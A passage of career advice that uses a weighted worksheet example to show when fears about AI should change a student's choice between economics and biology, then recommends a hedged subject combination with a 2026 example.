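Our student can use her worksheet to see whether AI should change her choice. Use in later work had a weight of 3 out of 10, and economics scored 9 on it. If she thinks AI will halve that score without affecting biology's, economics falls from 60 to 46.5, below biology's 54. If she thinks AI will halve the score for both subjects, biology averages 45.6 and economics stays slightly ahead. General alarm about jobs therefore doesn't justify switching unless she has reason to think AI will harm economics more than biology, which few people can judge with confidence several years ahead.

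A student who can't judge whether a forecast is right can choose a combination of subjects that would serve her either way. Fortune (2026) describes a student who changed her major to marketing because she thought AI could not replace conversation, relationships and critical thinking. She kept analytics as a minor and plans to take a one-year master's degree in it. If she turns out to be wrong about AI, she will have lost some depth in analytics but can still go back to it.
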